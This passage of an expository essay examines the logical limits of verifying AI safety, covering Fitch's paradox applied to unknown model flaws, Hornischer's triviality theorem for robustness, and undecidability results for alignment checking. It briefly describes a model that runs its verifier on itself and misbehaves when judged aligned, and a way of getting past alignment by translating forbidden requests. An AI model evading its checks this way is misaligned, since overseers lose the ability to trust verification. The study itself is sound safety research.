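| World 2, before | false | false | false |
| World 1, after | true | true | false |

Her statement is therefore self-refuting, like the outsider's letter. *To Be Announced* (2020) notes that even this statement is knowable if "knowable" means only that people can find out whether a statement is true, since the developers know after the announcement that it is false.

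Van Benthem contrasts self-refuting statements with self-fulfilling ones, which everyone in the audience knows once somebody has truthfully announced them. They include statements of atomic facts, and everything that can be built from atomic facts and their negations with "and", "or" and K. Every statement about the model's outputs can be rewritten in this form. So if it is true that the model never reveals its password on D, and a trustworthy source announces it, the developers know it and it stays true. (The logic takes the source for granted, and how anyone could have established the claim is a separate problem.)

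He also shows that Tennant's restriction allows too much if the aim is to learn about a particular model. One example is the statement "either x₀ leaks and the developers don't know it, or they know that it doesn't leak". It is Cartesian, meaning that knowing it involves no contradiction, because developers who had run x₀ and found it harmless would know it. In world 1 the statement is true, since x₀ leaks and the developers don't know it. But they can't know the statement until they rule out world 2, where both halves are false. Once they do, they know that x₀ leaks, which makes both halves false in world 1 too. So nothing they could truthfully learn about this model would bring them to know the statement.

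Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, identifies which statements are unknowable on logical grounds alone in S5, a standard logic in which people always know what they know and what they don't. In S5, a statement φ is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to its own Moore sentence, φ ∧ ¬Kφ (φ is true but not known). This follows almost directly from the definitions. A more informative result, which draws on earlier work by Holliday and Icard, is that φ is unknowable exactly when truthful announcements of φ, repeated often enough, always make it false. S5 idealises people, since real developers often fail to notice what they don't know. But the result suggests checking whether learning a safety claim would make it false, which it would not for the claim that a model is robust.

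Yamada also gives an example that applies to undiscovered flaws. Suppose the developers know that exactly one of the prompts x₀ and x₁ leaks, but not which. They can know the statement "either x₀ leaks and we don't know it, or x₁ leaks and we don't know it", even though neither half is knowable by itself, because one half is true whichever prompt leaks.

### Dating the ignorance

In the two-world example the developers also learn that the statement was true before they heard it. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* lists this among the accepted readings of "knowable": an agent comes to know what was true before the update. Putting a date in the sentence has the same effect. Let p be "x₀ leaks", and write Kₘp for "somebody knows p by the end of Monday" and Kₜp for the same with Tuesday. Suppose that on Tuesday somebody knows that the flaw existed on Monday and that nobody had found it by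 then:

Kₜ(p ∧ ¬Kₘp)

Kₜp and ¬Kₘp are then both true by the rules of the original proof. They don't contradict each other, because a person can know on Tuesday what nobody knew on Monday.

A correct check is sure to confirm a true statement only if the statement stays true during the check. Artemov and Protopopescu give an example in *A Bimodal Analysis of Knowability*. Holmes asks Watson to check whether it is raining, and the rain stops before Watson looks out. Watson answers "no rain", although it was raining when Holmes asked. They call a statement stable if, once true, it remains true. "x₀ leaks" is stable, since running a prompt doesn't change the parameters (whether a model can treat tests differently from ordinary use is a separate question). "Nobody knows that x₀ leaks" is unstable, because the check itself can make it false. "On Monday nobody knew that x₀ leaked" is stable, because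 nothing that happens later can change it.

Companies already write Moore sentences with dates, such as "The flaw was present from the release in March, and we did not know about it until June." The company can know that this is true.

This treatment does not work for "Nobody ever knows that x₀ leaks", because "ever" includes any later time at which somebody would learn it. Fitch's K also covers all times, so adding dates does not save the original principle. But assessors seldom need to know what people will never find out. They usually ask what the staff knew on the day of release, or what they know now.

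### Leaving Moore sentences out of "every truth"

*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* aims to keep the principle that every truth is knowable by restricting what "every" covers. Logicians usually assume that if two propositions belong to the domain that a quantifier such as ∀p ranges over, so does their conjunction. The paper drops that assumption. Its domain contains only propositions that a finite person can "grasp", meaning hold steadily as candidates for knowledge. You can understand a Moore sentence, and perhaps even believe it, but on this account you can't grasp it.

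The paper's small model is the one behind the three courses of events described earlier. Call the actual one, with the missed leak, s. Call the one in which the developers know of the leak t, and the one in which they know that x₀ is harmless u. The paper identifies a proposition with the set of situations in which it is true, and the domain has exactly four members:

- {s, t}: x₀ leaks.
- {u}: x₀ doesn't leak.
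- {t}: the developers know that x₀ leaks.
- {s, u}: the developers don't know that x₀ leaks.

As explained earlier, the principle is true and omniscience is false in s. In the model as printed, no situation is possible from t or u, not even t and u themselves, so the principle holds only in s. If each situation is made possible from itself, the principle holds in all three.

The Moore sentence is true only in s, and {s} is not in the domain. The paper therefore excludes the sentence from the truths that the principle covers, without making it knowable.

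Leaving {s} out of the domain has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The domain is closed under negation, so {t, u} must be left out as well. But {t, u} is the proposition that the developers haven't missed a leak on x₀, which an auditor would very much like to establish. It isn't self-defeating, and the developers would know it in both t and u. The paper also argues that holding two propositions together may exceed a finite person's capacity, so its rules don't guarantee that even a harmless conjunction is in the domain. Yet people easily grasp "no prompt in D leaks", which amounts to a conjunction of 10^5000 statements. The paper does show that one can state a knowability principle consistently, but it doesn't expand the set of truths about a model that developers could know.

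### Sorting safety claims

These replies disagree about much, but they all deal with statements that mention somebody's knowledge or ignorance. So you can ask first whether a safety claim mentions what anyone knows or believes, and then whether learning it would make it false. The table applies both questions to six claims, with K limited to the developers except in the last row.

| Claim | Mentions knowledge or belief? | What the proof puts out of reach |
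|---|---|---|
| The model is robust on domain D. | No | Nothing |
| The model never reveals its password on a prompt in D. | No | Nothing |
| The model is aligned with its developers' intentions. | No | Nothing |
| The model has no undiscovered failure modes. | Yes | Only knowing of a particular failure mode that it is one they never discover |
| The model is as safe as its developers believe. | Yes | The developers' knowing that it is less safe than they believe |
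| x₀ makes the model leak, and nobody ever finds out. | Yes | Anyone's knowing the claim |

The claim about alignment mentions the developers' intentions, but intending something is different from knowing it. Alignment may still be very hard to establish for other reasons.

A claim can mention knowledge and still be knowable. One example is "no undiscovered failure modes." If failure means leaking the password, the claim has the form ∀x(L(x) → K L(x)), meaning that the developers know of every leak. They could know this if, for example, they had proved that there were no leaks at all. They could also know that it is false, for example if a script counts three leaks but deletes the prompts before anyone sees them. The claim is far more demanding than it sounds, because developers who knew it and could go through everything they knew could infer that every prompt missing from their list of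 leaks was safe, which is a universal safety claim about all the remaining prompts.

The developers may also know that the model is as safe as they believe, if they have good evidence and judged it correctly. They can't know that it is less safe than they currently believe, at least if they are clear about what they believe, because learning this would change their minds. An outside auditor can know that the model is less safe than the developers believe, and the developers can know later that it was less safe than they believed in March.

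Yamada extends the analysis to what several people know about one another's knowledge. One of the examples, adapted to AI auditing, is "the auditors know about the leak, and the developers don't know that they do", which the auditors can know but the developers can't.

Fitch's proof alone doesn't make any ordinary robustness claim unknowable. It does rule out a complete account of both the model and what an evaluation programme's staff will ever know about it, which a very ambitious programme might want. If there is even one fact about the model that the staff never learn, the account has to include both that fact and their failure to learn it, and they can't know both.

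Ordinary robustness claims could still be unknowable for other reasons. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* notes that the derivation works for any operator, including knowledge, that applies only to truths and distributes over "and".

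## Why robustness cannot have every property wanted of it

Robustness is one such operator. A model that robustly shows a behaviour does show it, and a model that robustly shows two behaviours at once robustly shows each of them. Hornischer, in *Synthese*, uses this to prove that trustworthy behaviour is trivial if it satisfies all four principles below.

### From knowledge to robustness

Hornischer's statements describe what a model does on a given input. Let φ stand for a behaviour that an observer can describe, such as "the model classifies the image as a 2". On each input φ is either true or false. Two operators then take the place of K and ◇ (Hornischer writes both with boxes and diamonds):

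- Rφ means that the model robustly shows φ. Informally, it is true on an input if the model shows φ on every relevantly similar input.
- Eφ means that the model shows φ on some input, which need not resemble the present one.

The main steps of Fitch's argument now have counterparts:

| | Fitch | Hornischer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting principle | p → ◇Kp: if p is true, someone could know it | ¬φ → ER¬φ: if the model doesn't show φ, then on some input it robustly doesn't show φ |
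| Moore sentence | p ∧ ¬Kp: p is true and nobody knows it | ¬φ ∧ ¬R¬φ: the model doesn't show φ, but on some similar input it does |
| Unwelcome result | p → Kp: if p is true, someone knows it | ¬φ → R¬φ: if the model doesn't show φ, it robustly doesn't show φ |

Fitch's principle covers every truth, while Hornischer's covers only trustworthy behaviours, which he collects in a set T. He leaves trustworthiness undefined, suspecting that it is as hard to define as knowledge, and derives his result from a few assumptions about T. The result therefore applies to any definition that satisfies those assumptions.

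An "input" can also include the model's parameters, as well as a prompt or an image. Robustness can then require that slightly different training, for instance on the same data in another order, would have produced the same behaviour.

### The four principles

**Factivity** (Rφ → φ) is the property that if the model robustly shows a behaviour, it shows that behaviour. This is hard to deny, because every input is relevantly similar to itself.

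**Robustness** requires that φ → Rφ for every φ in T, meaning that whenever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly. Nobody should trust a classifier's "stop sign" label if a small sticker on the sign would have changed it. An expert group set up by the European Commission also requires trustworthy AI to be robust.

The **Countermodels** property is ¬φ → ER¬φ, for every φ in T. If there is an input on which the model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour, there is also one on which it clearly doesn't. Suppose a model narrowly fails to classify an image as a 7 because the image lies on the border between a 1 and a 7. That is acceptable, but there should be some other image, perhaps a neatly written 2 or a black square, that the model doesn't come close to classifying as a 7. If there were no such image, the model's classification of images as 7s would hardly deserve trust.

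**Moore-closure** is the principle that if φ is in T, so is "φ ∨ R¬φ" or something logically equivalent to it. A model with this compound behaviour either shows φ already or is at a safe distance from showing it, so nobody can trick it into φ with a small change to the input. This is the least obvious of the four principles, because you can trust a smoke alarm when it rings without trusting its silence. Hornischer argues that if a slight change can trick a model into classifying an image as a 2, the model was not very certain when it withheld that classification.

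The proof also uses classical logic, the assumption that R distributes over "and", and the assumption that logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.

### The proof

Let φ be any behaviour in T. Suppose the model doesn't show φ on an input s but does on some relevantly similar input.

1. ¬φ ∧ ¬R¬φ is true on s. This is the supposition.
2. Let ψ be "φ ∨ R¬φ". It is false on s, because both of its halves are.
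3. ψ belongs to T, by Moore-closure.
4. R¬ψ is true on some input t, by Countermodels.
5. R(¬φ ∧ ¬R¬φ) is true on t. This is line 4 with ψ written out.
6. R¬φ and R¬R¬φ are both true on t, by distribution.
7. ¬R¬φ is true on t, by Factivity. This contradicts the first half of line 6.
8. So there is no such input s, and ¬φ → R¬φ is true on every input.
9. φ → Rφ is true on every input, by Robustness.
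10. On every input, therefore, either Rφ or R¬φ is true.

Lines 5 to 7 repeat the contradiction in Fitch's proof, with R in place of K and ¬φ in place of p. The proof uses robustness only at line 9.

Line 10 gives Hornischer's definition of "trivial". A trivial behaviour has no decision boundary, meaning that no input is similar both to inputs on which the model shows the behaviour and to inputs on which it doesn't. The model may still show a trivial behaviour on some inputs and not on others. Two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of inputs, each relevantly similar to the next, connects them. The model shows a trivial behaviour on every input in a cluster or on none of them.

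A trivial behaviour can be exactly what developers want. For example, if a model never leaks the password on any prompt in D, it shows the behaviour "the answer doesn't contain the password" on every input in D, so the behaviour is trivial and also perfectly robust there. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to a universal safety claim of this kind. It is a problem for behaviours that a model should show on some inputs and not on others, such as recognising stop signs or refusing dangerous requests.

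### A threshold at 0.9

Hornischer discusses a classifier that computes the probability that an image shows a stop sign and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.9. A simplified version takes a number from 0 to 1 as input and answers "yes" if the number is above 0.9. Two inputs count as relevantly similar if they differ by less than 0.05.

The input 0.92 gets a "yes". The input 0.88 is only 0.04 away and doesn't. So the classifier doesn't answer "yes" robustly on 0.92, and "yes" fails the Robustness principle. The inputs fall into four ranges:

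- From 0 to 0.85, the classifier robustly doesn't answer "yes".
- Above 0.85 and up to 0.9, it doesn't answer "yes", but a small increase can make it do so.
- Above 0.9 and below 0.95, it answers "yes", but a small decrease can stop it.
- From 0.95 to 1, it robustly answers "yes".

The contradiction in the proof also appears in these numbers. The compound behaviour "yes, or robustly not yes" is absent only in the second range, which is 0.05 wide. For it to be robustly absent on some input, every input less than 0.05 away in either direction would also have to lie in that range. Those inputs span 0.1, so they cannot all fit, and Countermodels fails for the compound behaviour.

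Trusting only the robust "yes" answers, those on inputs from 0.95 upwards, does not solve the problem, because "robustly yes" is also a behaviour with a boundary. The classifier shows it on 0.95 but not on 0.92. If this behaviour must itself be robust, only the input 1 qualifies. If the requirement is applied once more, no input does.

Choosing a different threshold would not help. Suppose that a classifier answers "yes" on the input 1, and that every "yes" it gives is robust with a tolerance of 0.05. Then it also answers "yes" on 0.96. Since that answer is robust as well, it answers "yes" on 0.92, then on 0.88, and after 25 steps on 0. With a tolerance of 0.001, the same chain reaches 0 in just over a thousand steps. The classifier must therefore answer "yes" everywhere or nowhere.

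Hornischer proves this for every path-connected input space, meaning one where you can change any allowed input continuously into any other without passing through a forbidden one. The path can be divided into finitely many steps shorter than the tolerance, and the behaviour carries over from each step to the next. He finds it somewhat plausible that realistic images form such a space, so that you could turn a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 7 through realistic images alone, but he doesn't argue for it. His main theorem doesn't need this assumption.

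Text has no continuous paths, but a chain of similar prompts can link any two prompts in D if prompts that differ in one token count as similar. Replacing at most 1,000 tokens, one at a time, turns any prompt in D into any other. So if the model refuses some prompts in D and answers others, it must refuse at least one prompt and answer another that differs from it in a single token. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove a general result: if similar inputs may differ in one feature, only a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust everywhere. Such sensitivity to a single token need not be a fault in a language model, because replacing "defuse" with "build" in a question about a bomb ought to change the answer. If similar prompts must instead have the same meaning, a chain of them cannot link prompts with different meanings unless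 small differences in meaning are allowed to add up.

Fitch's proof is unnecessary when the tolerance is fixed, because similarity is then two-way. If 0.88 is similar to 0.92, then 0.92 is similar to 0.88. Suppose the model shows a behaviour on one of two similar inputs. By the Robustness principle, it shows the behaviour robustly there, so it also shows it on the other input. This already rules out a decision boundary. Hornischer's appendix shows that Countermodels and Moore-closure then hold automatically, so Robustness is the only principle one could reasonably give up. Fitch's proof is useful for definitions that don't rely on similarity being two-way.

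### Williamson's cold morning

Hornischer compares the chain to Williamson's argument about self-knowledge. Philosophers call a mental state luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are in it. Williamson divides a morning into milliseconds and imagines someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon.

Suppose feeling cold is luminous. At dawn a person feels cold and can know it. Knowledge has to be reliable, so they must also feel cold a millisecond later, when their state is almost the same. But then they can know it at that moment too, so they must feel cold a millisecond after that. Repeating this reasoning until noon implies that they feel cold then, when in fact they feel hot. Williamson concludes that feeling cold is not luminous, because at some point in the morning the person feels cold without being in a position to know it.

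In this comparison, feeling cold corresponds to answering "yes", and being able to know that one feels cold corresponds to answering "yes" robustly. Luminosity then corresponds to the Robustness principle, so by Williamson's reasoning we would reject that principle and accept that the classifier sometimes answers "yes" without doing so robustly, as it does on 0.92. That is true of an ordinary classifier, but Hornischer can't say it about an answer that people are supposed to trust, because he takes trustworthiness to require robustness.

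### Three definitions of robustness

Hornischer therefore looks for a definition of robustness under which a trustworthy behaviour can have a boundary. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions of global robustness and calls for more work on a precise one.

With a fixed tolerance, all four principles hold if a "trustworthy" behaviour is defined as one that is robust wherever the model shows it, but then only trivial behaviours qualify. Hornischer concludes that a fixed tolerance is too strong a requirement for all but the simplest tasks.

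He next lets the tolerance shrink as the input approaches the boundary, so that each input only needs some tolerance of its own. For an input of 0.92, the tolerance can be 0.02, and for 0.901 it can be 0.001. Every input above 0.9 has some room below it, so the classifier's "yes" is now always robust without being trivial. This definition is also practical because researchers disagree about how to measure the distance between images, but whether some tolerance exists doesn't depend on which of the usual measures they use.

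By the theorem, one of the principles must now fail, and it is Countermodels. The compound behaviour "yes, or robustly not yes" is absent on exactly one input, 0.9 itself. The classifier doesn't answer "yes" there, but the slightest increase makes it do so. The absence isn't robust, because it doesn't extend even a little way to either side. Hornischer sees no reason to expect that it should. (One could also refuse to trust any behaviour with a gap as thin as this. Countermodels then holds again, but Moore-closure fails.)

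Almost everything passes this test, because the scores that neural networks compute usually change continuously with the input. If an image scores above 0.9, small enough changes leave it above 0.9, so the network's "yes" is robust however badly the developers trained it. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of whether the classifier answers "yes" at exactly 0.9. If it did, "yes" would fail the test and "not yes" would pass. A tolerance smaller than a computer can represent is useless in practice, but requiring a minimum brings back the problems of a fixed tolerance. Hornischer suggests looking for a standard of similarity closer to human perception than pixel values are.

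Under the third definition, a behaviour is robust if it persists with a probability above some threshold when testers change the input at random, usually by a small amount. Hornischer states this for finitely many inputs, but it can also be applied to the example. Suppose the threshold is 2/3 and every change of less than 0.05 in either direction is equally likely. Changes to 0.92 then produce inputs between 0.87 and 0.97, and 70% of these get a "yes", so "yes" is robust on 0.92. On 0.91 the figure is 60%, so "yes" is not robust there. If the threshold were 1/2, "yes" would be robust wherever the classifier gives it, even though 49% of the changes to 0.901 would remove it.

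Hornischer gives a very small example of a non-trivial behaviour that is robust in this sense. The model has two inputs, a and b, and shows φ only on a. The threshold is again 2/3. A random change leaves a as it is with probability 3/4 and otherwise turns it into b. A random change to b produces a or b with equal probability. On a, φ persists with probability 3/4, so it is robust. The absence of φ is robust on neither input, since its probability after a random change is 1/4 from a and 1/2 from b. The Countermodels principle therefore fails. The example proves that the other principles allow a non-trivial behaviour to be robust, although a model with two inputs is poor evidence about real classifiers.

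The probabilistic definition also gives up Factivity, because something very probable can still be false. Giving up Factivity wouldn't be enough to avoid the theorem, since line 7 of the proof needs only a special case of it that Hornischer finds plausible for probabilities too. But it is worrying for safety. Suppose that x₀ makes the model leak its password and almost none of the prompts similar to x₀ do. By this definition the model robustly keeps its password on x₀ even though it leaks it there, and an attacker who knows x₀ would use that prompt rather than choose one at random.

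Another difficulty with the definition is the lottery paradox, which Hornischer mentions. Each of many statements can be highly probable even though their conjunction isn't. For example, a model might hold 1,000 passwords and reveal exactly one of them, each with equal probability, after any random change to a certain prompt. It keeps any given password secret with probability 0.999, so it robustly keeps each one secret, even though it always reveals one of them. The result also depends on how the testers choose their changes. If they leave the input unchanged nine times out of ten, every answer passes a threshold of 2/3.

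| Definition | Is "yes" robust on 0.92? | Is "yes" robust wherever the classifier gives it? | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance of 0.05 | No, because of 0.88 | No | None, so only trivial behaviours qualify |
| Tolerance that may shrink | Yes, with a tolerance of 0.02 | Yes | Countermodels |
| Probability above 2/3 | Yes, with probability 0.7 | No, it fails on 0.91 | Factivity in general, and Countermodels in Hornischer's two-input example |

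### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't limit what developers can know. The argument replaces K with R, and none of the four principles is about anyone's knowledge. The developers of the threshold classifier can know everything about it, including its answer on any input and the exact ranges in which a small change would alter that answer. They know that the Moore sentence about 0.88, "the classifier doesn't answer 'yes', but on a similar input it does", is true. From the theorem, they can even know without testing that any classifier that gives more than one answer on a connected space of inputs has some answers that aren't robust by the standard of a fixed tolerance.

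The theorem limits which definitions of robustness a model can satisfy on every input, including those next to a boundary. Probably no one should want robustness on every input. If an image really is halfway between a 1 and a 7, a change of a few pixels may reasonably decide which digit the model reports.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Hornischer yet, but researchers knew about the problem with fixed tolerances before his paper. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, treat it as obvious that a classifier can't be locally robust at every point unless it is degenerate. Izza and Marques-Silva give a proof and an example. They used standard software to train a classifier on five numbers, and it learned to switch classes at about 0.6946, when the nearest number in the training data was 0.7. If tested only on the training data, the classifier would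 appear robust for tolerances below about 0.0054, but at the switching point it isn't robust for any tolerance.

A certificate that the classifier is robust at 0.7, with a tolerance of 0.005, is correct, so Izza and Marques-Silva go too far in concluding that attempts to certify robustness are futile. But certificates for a few points do not show that the classifier is robust everywhere.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to have classes that lie far apart. Suppose that every input to the threshold classifier is either below 0.84 or above 0.96. The inputs then form two clusters, and with a tolerance of 0.05 every "yes" is robust. The behaviour is still trivial in Hornischer's sense, but he agrees that triviality is welcome in such a case. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different labels can both be locally robust only if they are more than twice the tolerance apart. Hornischer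 points out that in many tasks some inputs have close neighbours in both classes. The gap must also exist among all the inputs that people could submit, not just in the data that developers collected. In discussing methods that assume a distribution of inputs, Izza and Marques-Silva similarly point out that an improbable input can still occur.

A classifier can also abstain. Leino and colleagues call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within the tolerance of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. The threshold classifier could abstain from 0.875 to 0.925, answering "yes" above that range and "no" below it. No change of 0.05 or less would then turn a "yes" into a "no". *Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that any classifier can become globally robust in this sense by abstaining on every input outside a region where its answers are stable.

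This doesn't refute the theorem. "Yes" still isn't robust wherever the classifier gives it, because it answers "yes" on 0.93 and abstains on 0.9. Abstaining replaces the Robustness principle with a weaker requirement:

yes → R(yes ∨ abstain)

The theorem concerns behaviours that appear unchanged on both sides of the arrow. Here the right-hand side is weaker than the left-hand side, so a boundary can exist.

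Whether the weaker requirement is good enough depends on how much harm abstaining does. *Playing it Safe* (2019) recommends abstaining in safety-critical uses where no answer is better than a wrong one. But an attacker who can't turn a "yes" into a "no" may still be able to prevent an answer. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, in a choice between two classes, abstaining can increase robustness only by worsening performance on unaltered inputs, whatever rule decides when to abstain. A classifier that always abstains is perfectly robust, and *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) warns that frequent abstention leads towards this trivial classifier.

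Other researchers change the left-hand side of the arrow instead, and require robustness only for confident answers. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) counts a change of class as a violation only if the classifier was highly confident about at least one of the two inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) looks for the lowest confidence level above which no permitted change alters the class. If the threshold classifier's input serves as its confidence, that level is 0.95 for a tolerance of 0.05. The same paper also describes a weaker right-hand side, which allows a network to mistake an altered picture of a dog for a cat but not for a truck.

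This type of guarantee can be empty. With a tolerance of 0.2, the classifier's "yes" would be safe from 1.1 upwards, and no input is that large. The statement "every answer with a confidence of at least 1.1 is robust" is then true because there are no such answers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which develops a tool for checking confidence-based robustness, acknowledges this risk. Readers of such a guarantee should therefore ask how many ordinary inputs the model answers with the required confidence.

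### Explanations

Because the proof assumes so little about R, Hornischer can also read Rφ as "we can explain why the model shows φ". Factivity then means that we can explain only what the model does. T becomes the set of behaviours we can explain whenever they occur, so the Robustness principle holds by definition. Moore-closure follows if, whenever we can explain a behaviour, we can also explain why we can explain it, for instance by pointing to the explanation.

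Triviality would now mean that whenever we can't explain why a model doesn't show one of these behaviours, we can explain why it does. That is absurd, so Hornischer gives up Countermodels. Some explainable behaviour must then be absent on some input, even though no one can explain its absence on any input.

The unexplainable absence in the proof is the combined fact that the model doesn't show φ and nobody can explain why it doesn't. Explaining this fact would involve explaining why the model doesn't show φ, which the second half of the fact rules out. As with Fitch's unknowable truth, the obstacle comes from how the two statements are combined. It doesn't prevent anyone from explaining an ordinary refusal or a misread stop sign.

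## What algorithms can and cannot decide about a model

Once developers have defined the safety property they want, they still have to find out whether their model has it. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can take any other program as input and always correctly answer "safe" or "unsafe". Trained models are a special kind of program, though, and checking them is limited mostly by computing resources.

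### From the halting problem to safety

It can be very hard to tell whether a program will ever stop, or "halt". An example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for any program, whether it halts. Suppose H is such a method. Someone could then write a program C that runs H on C's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "halts", C runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C halts. H is wrong about C either way, so no such method exists. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no method can solve it for every input.

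Undecidability carries over to safety. Call a program unsafe if some input makes it print a password, and let Q be a program that prints the password at once. For any program e, build a new program in two stages:

1. It runs e without printing anything.
2. If e halts, it then does what Q does.

The new program prints the password if and only if e halts. So a method that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would also decide, for every e, whether e halts, and no method can do that.

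*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives this argument for any property that a program violates by doing some forbidden thing. The argument assumes that at least one program is unsafe, because otherwise "safe" is always the right answer. It also assumes that running another program before Q neither causes a violation nor prevents the one that Q causes. This second assumption can fail if the rule forbids printing the password only during the first thousand steps of a run, because running e may use up all thousand. Safety is then decidable, because a program can read at most a thousand symbols in a thousand steps, and a tester could in principle try every possibility.

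Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can tell for every program whether it has it. For example, whether a program ever gives a rude answer is undecidable. Whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines is decidable, because that depends on the program's text and not on what it does. Kang and Kim avoid relying on Rice's theorem because a program can do something forbidden during a run without leaving any trace in its final output.

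Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that a "judge" already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and says whether the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. No algorithm can then decide for every program whether it is aligned. They also argue informally that a model could contain the verifier's code, run that code on itself, and misbehave if the verdict is "aligned".

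The sketch of a formal proof has a gap. It constructs a program that is aligned if e halts and otherwise never produces output, so the proof works only if a program that never answers counts as misaligned. Under many definitions of safety, a program that does nothing is safe. The conclusion still holds, because the two-stage construction with Q avoids this problem and Rice's theorem applies whether or not a program that never answers counts as aligned.

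### A better search does not help

As with the password claim, one input and one run are enough to show that a program is unsafe. Logicians classify statements by what it takes to establish them. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has done the forbidden thing. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. The two statements of interest are:

- ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s): some input makes P do the forbidden thing within some number of steps.
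- ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s): no input ever does.

The claim that P is unsafe is what logicians call a Σ₁ statement, and a single exploit is a finite proof of it. The claim that P is safe is a Π₁ statement, and harmless runs prove it only if they cover every possible run.

This limit remains even though AI systems have become good at suggesting exploits. For example, an attack model trained on every exploit ever published could propose a million inputs for each program, and a checker could try them one by one. The procedure would label a program "unsafe" as soon as an input works and "safe" if they all fail. The "unsafe" labels would always be right, but Kang and Kim prove that the "safe" label would be wrong for infinitely many programs, however good the attack model and however large its budget, as long as the budget can be computed beforehand.

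The procedure must wrongly answer "safe" for infinitely many programs. If it did so for only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and have the procedure consult the table before answering. It would then be right about every program, which is impossible. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the inputs are chosen, so it applies equally to an attack model and to a script that tries inputs in alphabetical order. A better attack model finds exploits sooner and finds more within its budget, but a failed search still doesn't prove that the program is safe.

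"Infinitely many programs" can still be a tiny fraction of the programs anyone would write, and the theorem gives no error rate for searches on real models. The theorem also doesn't apply when there is a known limit on how far one has to search, as there is for the password claim.

### One method for all programs, or a proof about one program

People often read these theorems as saying that nobody can prove a particular AI model safe. That confuses two claims:

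- There is a method that gives the right verdict on every program.
- For every program, there is a method that gives the right verdict on it.

Turing and Rice refute the first claim. The second is trivially true, because if one program always prints "safe" and another always prints "unsafe", one of them is right about any given model. The developers don't know which one, and undecidability doesn't settle whether they can find out. Kang and Kim make the same correction by comparing safety with mathematics. No procedure can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, yet mathematicians prove particular theorems all the time.

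The theorems also don't rule out a verifier that may answer "don't know". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a model that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every model that has it. Undecidability means that no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish for all programs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that never certifies anything is sound. Practical tools are designed to certify as many models as they can while remaining sound.

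Trained models also differ from the programs in Turing's proof because they are finite. If prompts and numbers have limited length, brute force could in principle settle any claim about a model's outputs, as it could the password claim. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) accordingly assumes that a number in the model can take only finitely many values. Results about idealised models that store numbers with unlimited precision may not apply to real ones. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) warns that some of its infinite-precision theorems do not hold for finite precision.

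Whole computers are also finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and Kang and Kim acknowledge that Turing's theorem strictly doesn't apply to it. They still treat the safety of real systems as if the number of states were infinite, because no one can check every combination of billions of bits. That is reasonable for someone testing states one by one, but it doesn't show whether there is a faster way to determine that a system is safe.

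*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, argues that restricting the question to finite systems doesn't help much. It relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can settle whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct, but developers don't need a guarantee for every finite machine that could exist, because they release one version of a model to run on machines they can specify.

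### Models built from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude from undecidability that developers should build models whose design guarantees the property, instead of trying to check arbitrary models after training. Developers would start with components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it.

Their worked example is an ordinary neural network, which always halts because it is a stack of layers that each do a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the network's input has L bits, someone could run the judge on its outputs for all 2^L possible inputs. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, but checking it this way is infeasible when L is large.

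Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, in which the judge checks each output the model produces and replaces any it rejects with a standard acceptable one. This generalises the password filter and works for any model that is sure to halt. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Checking for a password takes a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to write a judge that recognises every harmful answer.

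A model that runs in a loop, such as an agent that keeps choosing its next action, may never stop, so the judge may never receive a final output. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to study each one.

The paper shows that combining parts preserves halting, but not that it preserves alignment. It even describes how alignment can be lost, by translating a forbidden request into one that the model accepts and then translating the answer back. Halting also isn't enough to make alignment decidable. Suppose a program takes a number n and prints the password if the nth even number above 2 isn't the sum of two primes. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever prints the password would again mean settling Goldbach's conjecture. The paper's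 argument works because it also limits the length of the input.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

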